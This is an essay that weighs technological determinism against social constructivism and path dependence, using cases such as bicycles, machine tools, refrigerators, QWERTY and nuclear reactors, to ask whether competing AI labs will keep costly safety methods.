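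Barnett and colleagues explain why people have restricted some technologies by looking at substitutes. Governments could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no close substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning is a harder case, but they argue that it would take decades or longer to bring a competitive advantage, and only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when its advantage is quick and overwhelming.

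The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". An engineer with doubts about automating everyone's work may find the job easier to accept if they believe the automation will happen anyway. This gives readers a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

For most customers, a model with a misuse filter is a close substitute for one without, whereas a conventional bomb is not a close substitute for a nuclear one. By the essay's own test about substitutes, a government could therefore restrict the unfiltered model fairly easily. A rule that kept labs from building more capable models for ten years would be much harder to sustain. Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and most of the safety methods that labs use involve delay or regulated use.

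### The critics

Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares the essay's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. Drago also has a business to promote. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, and he hopes this will keep people economically useful.

His most damaging charge is that nobody could prove the essay wrong. If people fail to develop a technology, the essay's defenders can say it offered no decisive advantage. If it appears late, they can say the observer should have waited longer. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but apparently never built carts. Their lack of draught animals doesn't fully explain this, since people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves. Drago concludes that either societies have some choice over what they develop, or the best solution doesn't always appear.

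A determinist can answer the charge of circularity by stating how large a technology's advantage is before seeing whether people adopt it. For AI labs, that means estimating how much a safety method disadvantages a lab before checking which labs kept it. Mechanize does not do this for its historical cases, and it gives examples of societies converging without counting the cases where they diverged.

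Drago's better counterexample is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, so governments and investors paid for them until experience and larger production lowered the price. This refutes the idea that policy can only delay the course of technology. But it doesn't show that people defied competition for long, because renewable energy spread widely once it became cheap. The closest parallel in AI safety is somebody paying for a safety method until research lowers the alignment tax, rather than one lab being willing to pay for it forever.

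He is less convincing when he says that people who truly thought their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. Something may be inevitable because so many people have reasons to do it, and each of them still gains by doing it first.

*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by senyakk, takes a position between the two. It answers a colleague who argued that a few people at a few moments have an outsized effect on history, so that technological paths diverge. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false, is an obvious example. The post accepts that automation is inevitable but says that people can still choose where, how fast and for whose benefit they use it. It also attributes early failures to timing. For example, Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used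 such vessels in combat.

The argument about exceptional people is stronger for AI than for mills because there are so few frontier labs. In an industry of five labs, one chief executive who insists on a test can determine what a fifth of the industry does. Selection among five companies is also noisy, because a good product or a failed chip order may matter more than the cost of testing. But Petrov had to make his decision only once, whereas an executive and any successors have to make the same decision again for every new model.

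The picture of the stream also leaves out coordination. Unlike water, people can agree to stop. They have built states, treaties and regulators that limit what competitors do to each other, and they may get better at coordinating. Companies in the same country don't settle disputes by force because a government prevents it. Dafoe's theory can accommodate this, because a stronger authority changes which practices survive beneath it. The determinist can fairly reply that competition then continues among governments, with no world government to settle it, and that a country that regulates its labs may worry about one that doesn't. That reply shows that coordination is hard, but not that it is futile, which is what the picture of the stream was supposed to show.

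### From "automation will come" to "this safety method will go"

Even if the determinists are right that AI will eventually do nearly all work, it doesn't follow that labs will drop a particular safety method. Engineers could reach the same level of automation with filters or without them, in 2035 or in 2050. The determinists predict a broad outcome over decades, while the strong claim is about what particular companies do, often over a few years.

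Selection works faster the more a safety method slows a lab's growth. If two labs start at equal size and one uses a method that makes it shrink by 2% a year relative to the other, it will still be 90% as large as its rival after five years and will take about 34 years to fall to half. If the method makes it shrink by 20% a year, it will fall to a third of its rival's size in five years. The determinist argument applies in both cases, but AI safety policies have a short history, and a researcher could learn much about selection in that time only from the second case. The researcher would also have to separate the effect of selection from everything else that makes labs grow at different speeds.

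Some safety delays don't accumulate. A lab that holds each finished model for eight weeks while working on the next one is always eight weeks late but falls no further behind. If each hold also delays the start of the next model by eight weeks, the lab is 48 weeks behind after six models. So a determinist should worry more about safety work that takes researchers and computing power away from development than about a fixed wait before release. The fixed wait can still be costly if customers leave during it and don't return, since the lost revenue would have paid for later models.

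A delay can be worthwhile even if the outcome is the same. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who calls himself a technodeterminist compared to most people, adds lakes and glaciers to the image of a stream. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and the Amish still live without much of modern technology. The essay also argues that the British Empire was too expensive to last, so all its colonies would eventually have become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

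Slowing AI development can be worthwhile even if it brings "only a delay." If the main danger from AI comes during the transition, because developers build systems before they know how to control them, a few extra years of safety research could prevent a disaster even though the same systems arrive in the end. *Water Above the Ocean* makes the related point that faster progress gives society less time to prepare. It also acknowledges that slowing down does harm, since some people will die because technologies that could have saved them came later than they could have. The benefit of a delay also depends on how people use the time. A lab that pauses while a reckless competitor catches up may gain nothing.

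Dafoe raises a similar question about methods that help both safety and sales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about advanced AI did much to develop the technique, which then became central to making chatbots useful. Dafoe suggests that without their work the market might have demanded a solution anyway, perhaps two years later. On this view, people who care about safety should look for methods the market would not supply in time. A two-year delay, though small in the history of technology, could make a large difference in the development of dangerous AI.

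### What determinists should expect of labs

The determinist position implies that costly safety methods will survive where labs have slack, meaning more resources than they need to keep up with their rivals. A lab with a large lead, a rich parent company or patient investors can keep using a method that a struggling lab cannot. Isolation has the same effect, because it keeps more competitive outsiders away. In Dafoe's main historical case, Japan turned away from firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

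As slack disappears, costly safety methods should become less common across the industry. Some labs will drop them and others will keep them but lose ground, so a count of policy changes would miss part of the effect. As in the Armstrong model, the most expensive methods should go first, and under selection this applies especially to those that slow the development of each later model. Methods that customers pay for should stay or spread. Selection may take years, whereas a lab in the Armstrong model cuts safety as soon as a close rival makes it necessary. The first signs of selection may be lost customers, investors or staff at labs that refuse to cut anything.

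A stronger power can stop the decline, but only if it enforces the method on every competitor that matters. An American law protects careful American labs from careless American ones, but not from a foreign lab that can sell to the same customers without following the rule. The determinist would therefore expect national safety rules to come under pressure when foreign labs catch up, and to last longer when governments keep those labs out of the market or agree on common rules.

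It would count against the determinist if more labs adopted an expensive safety method that no customer pays for and no authority requires, even as their slack shrank. One lab keeping such a method for a year or two would not count against the determinist, unless the method was so expensive that the lab should already have fallen behind.

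## The constructivist case that efficiency alone decides little

Any test of determinism needs an estimate of how much a safety method disadvantages a lab. Social constructivists doubt that anyone can make that estimate without first asking who is judging. In their view, people often disagree about what a machine is for, and while they disagree, no design is simply more efficient. By the time everyone accepts a measure of efficiency, one group has usually won the argument, so it can't be used to explain why that group won.

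The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, a later version of a 1992 essay, gives two reasons for thinking that efficiency alone decides little. An engineering problem usually has several workable solutions, and people with different interests choose among them. People also tend to redefine the problem while solving it. Feenberg thinks the second reason is more conclusive but harder to grasp.

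### How riders settled what a bicycle was

The standard example is the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their method from sociologists of science, who try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A historian who follows them can't say that a machine succeeded because it worked, since whether it worked, and for whom, is part of what the historian has to explain.

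The historian begins by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the machine. These groups may include people who never use it, such as the bicycle's opponents, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. The historian then looks for interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups see different problems in the same machine and so want different designs. Next, the historian asks how the dispute reached closure, the point at which one design came to seem the obvious choice. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a further stage, in which the historian relates closure to the wider society.

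The bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so going faster at the same pedalling rate required a bigger wheel. One 1892 model had a 56-inch wheel. Its riders were mostly young men "of means and nerve" who cycled for sport. Women and older men saw a machine that could throw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone. Women were also not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

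Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were really two machines, a macho one and an unsafe one. Makers who saw the macho machine built even higher wheels, while those who saw the unsafe one lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back. The low-wheeled Bicyclette of 1879, with a chain driving the rear wheel, looks in hindsight like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while some designs that now look like dead ends went on sale. The high wheel was better for speed and the low one for safety, so "more efficient" had no agreed meaning.

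The air tyre helped to settle the dispute. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, a problem on small wheels that sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think they had. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on mud, and one reviewer thought its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use. Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed until it outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem, because the tyre won over racers and the public as a way to go faster. By 1898, "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

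A determinist could fairly count this ending as evidence for their view, since the tyre won on a racetrack and no redefinition would have saved it if it had been slow. So the bicycle's history supports a narrower claim than constructivists sometimes make. Social groups choose the test, but once they have chosen it, physical performance can quickly decide the outcome. Racers also took up the safer bicycle because it had become faster, not because they had come to care about safety. By analogy, a safety method for AI should spread most easily when it solves a problem for people who aren't worried about safety.

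Disputes can also end without anyone solving the problem, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. An advertisement for the Facile, a somewhat lower version of the Ordinary, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still dangerous. An AI lab could end a dispute about safety the same way with a reassuring test result, if customers accepted it and stopped asking about the problem.

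### Machine tools and the people who wanted to control them

In the bicycle case, nobody had much power over anybody else. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, studied the automation of machine tools, where the buyers were large companies and a government. Machine tools cut metal into parts, and until the 1940s skilled machinists guided them with cranks and levers. After the Second World War, engineers looked for a way to automate the tools while keeping them versatile, because most workshops made small batches of many different parts.

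General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed one solution, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape guided the machine as it made copies, so the skill still came from the machinist. In the rival method, numerical control, programmers in an office turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the tool's path and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

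The Air Force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft, some of which required a machine to move along four or five axes at once. It also wanted a common programming language so that it could move work between factories quickly, for instance after an enemy attack. Cost mattered much less to it. Managers at the big manufacturing companies wanted control over the pace of work. Machinists controlled the machines and had long used that control to hold back output, partly because they feared that working faster would lead to lower piece rates or layoffs. Noble quotes one visitor to a record-playback demonstration who asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer told Noble that with numerical control, management no longer depended on the operator.

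Record-playback would have suited the machinists better, because they wanted to keep their skill, their pay and some say over their work. Noble cites a 1968 British study which found that machinists kept both their pay scale and control of the whole process only where the workshop used record-playback or a similar system.

Noble gives more evidence on who paid for numerical control, and how little anyone checked the returns, than on what a part cost under each method. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on developing the technology and transferring it to industry. Until 1953 only one toolmaker was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories and to pay the contractors while they learned to use them. Toolmakers' research spending rose eightfold between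 1951 and 1957. The Air Force's programming language needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Aircraft companies could absorb the trouble and expense because many had contracts that covered their costs plus a profit, but small workshops could not. Companies rarely checked whether a new machine had earned what its buyers predicted, and Noble says that numerous users went bankrupt after believing the salesmen.

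Record-playback could match the accuracy of numerical control, to a thousandth of an inch, and it needed no programmers. But Noble concedes that it couldn't do the four- and five-axis work, and that numerical control promised larger savings on templates, tooling and labour. A determinist can use this concession. The Air Force wanted difficult parts because it was competing with the Soviet Union, so military pressure of the kind Dafoe describes explains part of the outcome. It doesn't explain why numerical control also took over simpler jobs, or why managers kept operators away from the programming. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators couldn't write the simpler programs, and they said the work was too hard for them. When he pointed out that operators already did comparable things, one of the managers finally admitted, "We don't want them to."

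Numerical control did not achieve what the managers had hoped. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so factories still needed skilled people at the machines. Operators turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 percent. Some managers locked the dials, then found that the workers had needed them to produce usable parts.

Noble ends by comparing two factories of about the same size that made similar products on the same types of computer-controlled machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, the operators routinely edited them, and one programmer said the operators usually knew best. The Norwegian metalworkers' union was powerful, had commissioned its own research into the new technology and had a shop steward who specialised in computer systems. This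 comparison is more relevant to AI labs than the contest between the two inventions, because the factories used the same technology but followed different practices. But the Norwegian factory belonged to the state, which may have protected it from competition. Noble also argues that Lynn's rules reduced quality and wasted working time, so letting operators edit programs may not have been a burden.

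### Why refrigerators hum

Sometimes a large seller matters more than a large buyer. Most refrigerators hum because a motor drives a compressor. A gas refrigerator has no motor and makes almost no noise. Its flame drives ammonia out of water as a vapour, which later condenses, evaporates and cools the box. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked in a 1985 essay, *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*, why American households nearly all ended up with the noisy kind. The journalist Maggie Koerth-Baker, quoted in Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (2012), says Cowan's main point is that the world is full of "failed machines" that worked just fine.

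Electric refrigerators were not obviously safer than gas ones. Early refrigerants were poisonous, and machines with moving parts tended to leak. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Dynamic Duo Confronts Refrigerator Menace*, Albert Einstein began working on refrigerators after reading about a family killed by such a leak. Gas refrigerators had drawbacks too, since they burned fuel indoors and early models needed a supply of cooling water.

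Cowan argues that the electric refrigerator won because much bigger companies backed it, including General Electric, General Motors, Kelvinator and Westinghouse. The main American maker of gas refrigerators was Servel, a smaller company that used a Swedish design. General Electric could pay for years of research, build a factory for mass production and advertise heavily before it knew whether refrigerators would be profitable. Electricity companies, which bought generating equipment from General Electric, also helped to sell electric refrigerators because they wanted to promote an appliance that used current day and night. Servel had a good machine but could not match General Electric's spending.

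The money changed the product as well as its sales. Research and mass production made electric refrigerators cheaper and more reliable, so a family that compared the two types in 1940 may have been right to choose the electric one. But the family could not learn from that comparison how good gas refrigerators would have been after the same investment. Competition did help decide the result, because the big companies were seeking profit, but it favoured the machine they expected to profit from most, which was not necessarily the best one for households.

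Cowan's case suggests that the cost of an AI safety method depends partly on who has tried to reduce it. If the richest labs adopt a way of monitoring their models, their engineers will probably make it faster and cheaper. An equally sound method that only a small lab uses may stay expensive, and people may then take that as proof that it was never practical.

### When people stop counting a cost

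Feenberg goes further and argues that people stop weighing the cost of a safety standard once it is settled. He calls a settled standard built into a product's design a technical code, and writes that breaking the code to save money "is a crime, not a trade-off". One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Once American law required thicker walls and safety valves, a proper boiler was one that had them. Engineers treated the extra metal as "an intrinsic production cost", and nobody kept comparing the safe boiler with a cheaper one that might explode.

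His other main example is child labour. When the British Parliament debated limits on factory working hours in 1844, opponents predicted poverty and the loss of trade to foreigners. Sir James Graham said that British manufacturers were in a "close race of competition" with other countries and that a shorter day for women and children would be fatal. Parliament did eventually limit working hours and remove children from the factories, and industry survived. Children went to school instead and started work later with more skill and discipline, and engineers came to design machines for such workers. Factory owners had considered child labour a technical necessity, but it depended on the workforce they had at the time.

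The arguments of 1844 closely resemble the claim that a careful AI lab must fall behind. The 1844 prediction was wrong, but Britain was then the leading industrial country and could withstand some mistakes. One law also bound all British factories, so no owner had to bear a cost that a neighbour avoided.

Feenberg's account challenges the idea that each safety method carries a fixed alignment tax. A technical code can change the tax in several ways, which he tends not to distinguish. Suppose that testing for dangerous abilities takes 3% of a lab's development budget. If only one lab runs the test, it is at a disadvantage to its rivals. If buyers or a law require the test from every lab, each still spends the 3%, but none is at a disadvantage. If engineers then design their training software around the test, the cost may fall to 1%. And if the test becomes so routine that no budget lists it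 separately, a manager looking for savings may never think of cutting it.

After a few decades, the alignment tax may even become impossible to measure, because no lab would have built an untested system in years and nobody would know how well one would perform or how much it would cost. The tax is easiest to measure when the method is new and rivals still do without it, which is also when the tax is likely to be highest.

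The cost is still real. Thick boiler walls take more iron than thin ones, and computing power spent on tests isn't available for training. Feenberg accepts that calculations of costs and benefits have some use during a transition, before better designs arrive. AI safety is in such a transition, and his examples don't show that a careful lab can survive until it ends. He also assumes that better designs usually arrive. They did for boilers, but nobody can promise the same for every method of controlling AI.

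### What the case studies leave open

Critics have doubted whether record-playback was ever a serious rival to numerical control. Noble expanded his study into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which Kuttner and Fallows discussed in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that numerical control was used mostly in small workshops, where it did the opposite of deskilling workers. He considered the aerospace companies Noble studied untypical and said they had fewer than 10% of the machines in use. Fallows, who had reviewed the book favourably, admired the history but thought it overstated how far automation oppresses workers.

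*David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial article from the Society for the History of Technology, describes other criticisms. The labour historian David Brody shared Noble's interest in workers' control but found his approach dogmatic. Merritt Roe Smith, who later co-edited *Does Technology Drive History?*, praised the research but objected that Noble neglected economic explanations in favour of social and political ones. This gap is serious because hardly anyone used record-playback on a large scale, so there is little evidence of what it would have cost. Noble shows that numerical control did not win through a fair comparison of costs, but he can't show that such a comparison would have favoured record-playback.

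The choice of cases is also a problem. Pinch and Bijker study periods when several designs were competing, because differences of interpretation are easiest to see then. This is a sensible way to learn how such disputes work, but it doesn't show how common they are. Someone who studied only elections that ended in a recount would greatly overestimate how often elections are close. Dafoe would add that a dispute lasting 20 years is weak evidence of what survives for a century.

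A much more expensive option might have no chance even if groups interpret efficiency differently. The rival bicycles and refrigerators were all good enough to sell, and Feenberg claims only that people choose among workable solutions. So the evidence fits a mild constructivism, in which social choices matter alongside technical limits. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes this from stronger versions. A mild constructivist can explain why one lab keeps a filter that adds 2% to its costs while another drops it, but would have little reason to expect any lab, without outside help, to keep a method that doubled the cost of every model.

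Langdon Winner's *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) accuses constructivists of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice", in a passage quoted on STS Infrastructures' page of the same title. He argues that they explain why a design succeeded but seldom ask how it affected people's lives. He also thought the method neglected power. A historian who lists the groups that took part in a dispute can easily miss those who were never able to. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later discussion of the method's difficulties, tries to repair it with ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations.

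Winner's criticism applies especially to catastrophic risks from AI. Most people whom an accident could harm neither build nor buy the models, and future generations can't take part in the dispute over safety. If labs, customers and investors agree that a model is safe enough, that dispute has reached closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense, even if the model is dangerous. The charge of ignoring power applies less to Noble and Feenberg, because power is their main subject.

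### Predictions about labs

If constructivists are right, labs under equal competitive pressure will differ in which safety methods they keep. Two labs with similar funding and similar distance from the leader may make opposite decisions about the same filter because one sells mainly to hospitals and the other to programmers, or because one has staff who would resign if it dropped the filter. Determinists would expect such labs to become more alike as competition continues.

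The safety methods a lab keeps should depend on which groups can define an acceptable model. Staff can refuse to build a model, customers to buy it and insurers to cover it, and governments can forbid it. A single rich buyer may be enough to set the standard. The Air Force created a market for numerical control by paying for what it wanted. A government that wrote a demanding safety test into its contracts might likewise spread that test through the industry, even if it was expensive. But if the buyer regarded a model's refusals as faults, its influence could work against safety.

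Some practices that labs now describe as costs should also become ordinary engineering. Labs would stop announcing them, new employees would learn them as part of the job, and other tools would come to depend on them. These practices should then survive even when a rival catches up. Determinists expect labs to drop the most expensive methods first, while constructivists expect them to start with the most disputed, so that a cheap filter that irritates users might disappear before a costly test that everyone considers part of a proper release.

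These predictions are hard to refute after the fact, because a researcher can nearly always find some group that wanted what happened. To test them, the researcher must identify the groups and their demands beforehand. It would then count against constructivists if labs with very different staff, customers and governments dropped the same methods as their leads narrowed, starting with the most expensive. It would count against them even more if labs gave up a practice that everyone had long treated as ordinary engineering, simply because a competitor had stopped doing it.

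## How early choices and large systems become hard to reverse

Constructivists explain how one group's idea of a good machine wins, but not why people who want something else may keep that machine for generations. On more than half of the world's railways, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from a tramway for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other builders. Most engineers have preferred a wider gauge, according to Puffert's research survey *Path Dependence*. But a railway gains by matching the lines it connects to, so later builders nearly always copied their neighbours.

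Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on early and sometimes accidental events, so a worse option can win and stay in use. If path dependence is common, determinists can't conclude that a practice is efficient just because it survived. A costly safety method might also last in an AI lab because too much else has come to depend on it, as an awkward gauge lasts on a railway.

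### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur published the standard model of lock-in in 1989. Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that Arthur's article has more than 13,000 citations, and credits it with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model's assumptions.

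Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each user keeps the old machine until it wears out, then must immediately choose a replacement. Users take whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and never switch. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to attract the first customers. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience. Two equally common types of user, with different tastes, arrive in random order.

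Suppose R-users value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, S-users value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone.

1. At first, users follow their own tastes. If an R-user comes first and chooses A, an S-user who comes next values A at 8.5 and B at 10, and chooses B.
2. If R-users then happen to arrive more often, A builds up a lead. For S-users, A starts 2 points behind B and gains half a point on it for each adopter by which it leads.
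3. When A leads by 4, S-users are indifferent. When it leads by 5, they prefer A.
4. R-users preferred A all along, so from then on everyone chooses A, its lead keeps growing, and B never gets another user.

The table shows what happens when the same ten people, five of each type, arrive in different orders.

| Order of arrival | Users who choose A | Users who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Five R-users, then five S-users | 10 | 0 |
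| Five S-users, then five R-users | 0 | 10 |
| R and S in turn | 5 | 5 |

A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each new user, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal restatement, calls the two points of no return absorbing barriers. If indifferent users follow their own tastes, the lead reaches one of them after 25 arrivals on average. A and B are equally likely to win, and someone who knew every user's tastes but not the order of arrival could not predict the winner.

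In this example neither technology is better, so the result is arbitrary but not clearly bad. Puffert reproduces another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes and still ends up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 point for every ten adopters. B starts at 4 but gains 3 points for every ten. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first user chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because whoever tried B first would have to deal with its early faults. Many safety methods are probably like B, clumsy until several labs have used and improved them.

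The model also implies that the same correction costs far more later. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 for B wins over the next S-user. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 48.

Lock-in from early choices depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive as it spreads, because the good sites for dams run out and each new dam costs more. Arthur found that in such cases chance events average out and rival technologies share the market in predictable proportions. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can survive if the improvements from adoption run out before either has won the market.

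### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of path dependence is QWERTY, the standard keyboard for English. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. The gunmaker Remington began making the machine in 1873. It sold slowly, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. By then, inventors had found ways to build typewriters that avoided the jamming. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, with one row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

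QWERTY still became the standard. David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and teachers taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. He identified three conditions that then locked in the layout.

- A keyboard is of little use without typists who know it, and typists need machines that match their training.
- The more people used QWERTY, the cheaper and more convenient it became for the next typist or employer.
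- Typists couldn't easily unlearn a keyboard, while manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to typists.

Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system, he cited a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently found that typists retrained on it became fast enough to repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

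In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine, they wrote that they got a copy of the Navy report from Dvorak International after several major libraries failed to find it.

In the Navy's test, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Another 18 took extra training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. It also compares the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four. Averaging the early tests raised the QWERTY group's starting speed, which by itself cut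 its measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak himself owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later investigator, ran this one.

These faults make the Navy's result nearly worthless, but they don't prove that the keyboards are equally good. The General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956) reports a fairer test, with ten typists on each keyboard and identical instruction. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, the Dvorak group needed 100 hours just to regain its old speed, and the test found no advantage in switching. With only 20 typists, the test could easily have missed a small difference. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most,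 while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

If typing on Dvorak is 5% faster, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining has to type for about 2,000 more hours to recover the time. Someone who typed all day for years might gain. But even a real improvement can fail to spread, because she would need a Dvorak machine in every office where she worked, and an employer who paid for her training would lose the benefit if she left.

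In the most recent challenge, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for its original machine, where two neighbouring typebars could jam if the typist used them in succession. Typing Mark Twain's book about the Mississippi would use neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was no accident of history. That is a fair correction to the popular story, but David also knew that Sholes had been trying to prevent jams. QWERTY is still a case of path dependence because it remains standard a century after the problem it solved disappeared.

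### Mistakes that someone could have corrected

Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists were using "path dependence" to make several different claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they separate it into three degrees.

| Degree | What happened | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but no harm comes of it | Parting one's hair on the left for life |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Buying a video format before a rival format shows its full potential |
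| Third | People know of a better option and could feasibly reach it, but don't | Keeping a video format after people know that switching would more than repay its cost |

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the first two kinds are common but only the third is a real market failure. They doubt that it happens often, because people who can see that B will eventually be better have a reason to act. For example, an owner of B could sell it below cost until enough people had adopted it, then raise the price. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns the technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis also don't count the old choice as inefficient if switching would cost more than it gained.

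Puffert's best counterexample is the coal wagon. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and rules from the previous century required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until it had replaced most of them. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines. Whether this counts as third-degree path dependence depends on the cost of changing the rules earlier, which nobody seems to have calculated.

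The evidence therefore supports only a fairly modest version of the claim that markets lock in inferior technology. Early leads influence which of several workable options becomes the standard, and a standard can outlast the reasons for adopting it. There is much less evidence that markets often keep a far worse technology when people know of a better one and could afford to switch.

The argument that someone will profit from correcting a mistake is weaker when the mistake concerns safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. The owner of a safer technology may therefore see the mistake and still have no commercial reason to correct it.

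### Why most nuclear reactors use ordinary water

Nuclear power is a more serious case than keyboards because the locked-in design may also be more dangerous. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Other designs use gas or heavy water. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

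In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used Arthur's theory to explain why light-water reactors became the dominant design. The US Navy had developed them to drive submarines. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to show quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and adapting the submarine design was faster than developing and comparing alternatives. Engineers then learned from each plant they built, which made light water the sensible choice for the next one.

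Buyers had little chance to correct the choice. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the manufacturers lost heavily on 14 early plants they sold ready to run. The low prices of these plants led electricity companies to underestimate what later ones would cost. The companies ordered most of the plants America would build before the first commercial plants had produced real figures on construction and operation.

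There is strong evidence that light water had an early lead, but much weaker evidence that it is inferior. The case for inferiority rests mainly on scientific and engineering arguments about how good other designs might have become with equal development, which nobody tested. Some history suggests that light water was not inferior. France built gas-cooled reactors but abandoned them for light water in 1969. Britain built them for decades, but chose light water for Sizewell B, its last nuclear plant of the twentieth century. Cowan's defenders can reply that by then light water had benefited from years of American experience. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, goes beyond this evidence in stating that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical".

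Cowan's study shows how an industry can settle on a design before anyone has compared its long-term safety with that of the alternatives. The dominance of light water reactors doesn't show that they were the best design, but the study doesn't show that another would have been better either.

### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian who studied Britain's local power stations, was interested in organisations that lobby governments and look for new uses for their old equipment, which the users in Arthur's model never do. He used the term technological momentum for the way a large technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and institutions gather round it. He counted engineers, companies, laws and university courses as part of the system, along with the machines.

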